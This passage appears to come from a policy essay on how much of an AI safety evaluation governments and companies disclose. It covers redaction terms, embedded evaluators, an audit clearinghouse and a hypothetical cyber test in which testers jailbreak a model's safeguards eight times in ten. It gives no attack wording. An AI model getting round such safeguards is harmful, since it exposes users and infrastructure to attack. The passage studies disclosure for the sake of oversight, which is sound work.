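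METR's publication terms with AI companies have varied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. But when METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. Editing is worse for readers than redaction because it leaves no visible gap.

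### Release after a fixed delay

Security researchers often publish on a deadline. Google's Project Zero gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero normally withholds the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the patch. Because the maker knows the date in advance, it has a strong reason to hurry.

Officials could also set the publication delay for evaluations before they see any results, so that anyone could check whether they published on time. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months, which suggests that general capability scores need a delay of about half a year at most, if any.

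This design would fail if an agency could keep extending the deadline without explanation. It also would not suit instructions for biological weapons, for which there is no patch.

### Outsiders who may read everything

Vetted researchers could check findings that the public can't see. The EU already does this for social media. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for private data from the largest platforms. A national regulator, not the platform, decides whether they qualify, though the platform can object that disclosure would harm security or reveal trade secrets.

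AI developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

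Each evaluator with such access is another place secrets can leak from. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers discuss unreleased models only by codename. Even so, it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and had tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its system in May. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses. These incidents are a reason to fund evaluators' security properly, and perhaps to limit how many evaluators hold the most sensitive material.

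The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026) proposes to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors could then write harsh reports without fear of losing the client, a fear METR admitted had influenced some of its drafting on the Hugging Face attack.

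The proposal's four recommendations cover oversight, accreditation, funding and the assignment of auditors, so policymakers would still have to decide what the public may read. They could borrow from company auditing, which the proposal cites as a model. A US board inspects audit firms and publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm has not fixed the problems within a year. A clearinghouse could treat weaknesses in a model's safeguards the same way.

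That board also shows how such a system can be corrupted. In 2018 US prosecutors charged former board employees and KPMG partners over leaks to the firm about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. An AI clearinghouse would hold similar secrets about upcoming tests. Developers would also opt in, so one that expected a bad result could stay out. Small developers might struggle to pay the fees.

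The clearinghouse would also be a federal body. The proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed agencies to more partisan influence, and relies on private auditors partly for that reason. But a president who could pressure the clearinghouse might influence which auditor it assigns to each company.

### Inspectors general and legislators

An inspector general, a watchdog inside a government agency, could with the right clearance read the classified test results and tell the public whether officials had followed their own rules. The Small Business Administration's inspector general did something similar when it challenged managers over their fraud-detection model. Inspectors general must post most of their unclassified reports online, but they oversee agencies, not AI developers. The president can also remove them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

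Legislators can question companies as well as officials. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. He asked the company to explain each redaction by 4 December if it refused (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Anthropic refused on the last day. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, repeated the general reason for the cuts but did not explain each one. White accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that Anthropic's reason for keeping the material from competitors did not rule out showing it privately to a committee.

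Anthropic has some reason to hesitate before giving the committee documents in confidence. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. Anthropic would have to trust this committee not to do the same. The committee can order people in Britain to produce documents, but it has almost no practical way to punish a refusal. Congress would have more power over an American company, and Mowshowitz supports a call for it to subpoena Anthropic.

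Legislators who read secret information may also be unable to disclose the problems they find. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not give details, which the public learned two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

### Congress, Amodei and the White House

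Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers of the largest models take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, which would include classified tests, before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill mainly aims to inform the department and Congress, so the public could end up knowing little more than it does now. The draft Great American AI Act could reduce what the public knows if courts decided that it overrode California's requirement that developers publish risk assessments.

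*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, whose *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already argued that transparency alone was no longer sufficient. Such a law would give evaluators and officials much more information, but how much reached the public would depend on who controlled the redactions. If embedded evaluators worked on the terms METR had in November, readers would often get a conclusion without the evidence.

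Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that these ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and they have an interest in shaping the rules. But the plan would also restrict Anthropic's own research, and legislators could reduce the cost for small companies by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as California's law does with many of its duties.

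The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

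The Super Intelligence Force, which is to put the accord into practice, may also let the industry regulate itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit company leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers. That body generally needs the commission's approval for new rules, which the public can comment on first, and it publishes disciplinary decisions. Without similar legal duties, an AI body could write and enforce weak rules in private.

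| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Amodei's plan | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory, if passed | Mandatory, if Congress adopts it | Voluntary |
| Who gets the information | Department of Energy and Congress | Government, auditors and embedded evaluators | Company boards and auditors |
| What the public would see | Little, unless officials chose to publish | Depends on who controls redactions | Depends on the companies |
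| Main weakness | Much of the testing could be classified | The largest companies may shape the rules | Companies largely police themselves |

### One cyber evaluation, divided three ways

Suppose CAISI tests an American company's model in March 2027, a month before release. With its safeguards switched off, the model solves 62 of 100 hacking tasks. It also finds five unknown flaws in real software, one of them in a controller that water plants use and cannot easily update. With the safeguards on, testers find a jailbreak that works in eight of ten attempts. CAISI could divide the results like this:

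| Public on release day | Public after a fix, or by a set deadline | Never, or not while still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, test dates and settings | The four flaws that software makers can patch | Working attack code |
| The score of 62%, with a margin of error and other models' scores | How the model found those flaws | The flaw in the water-plant controller |
| That testers got past the safeguards, and how often | A general description of the jailbreak | The exact wording of the jailbreak, if it might work on other models |
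| What officials asked the company to change, and whether it did | Edited records of the test runs | The test tasks |
| The number and subjects of the withheld findings | | |

The first column would be enough for many buyers and legislators. With 100 tasks, the score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a hospital would know not to give much weight to the difference between this model and one that scored 55%.

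A jailbreak is the hardest finding to classify as public or protected. Announcing that one exists gives attackers a reason to look for it, but hiding it lets customers rely on safeguards that fail. CAISI could disclose that the jailbreak exists without revealing the method, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5. It could reasonably wait a few weeks for the company to block the jailbreak, provided that it published by a fixed date even if the jailbreak still worked.

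CAISI would draft the division between published and protected findings, and the company could mark the words it wanted to protect and explain why, as carmakers do in crash reports. An official outside the testing team would rule on those requests within, say, ten working days. Once a year, an inspector general would compare the full reports with the public ones and publish the number of unjustified cuts. The staff time required is a real objection given CAISI's small budget, but the first column consists mostly of facts that the testers would have to write down anyway.
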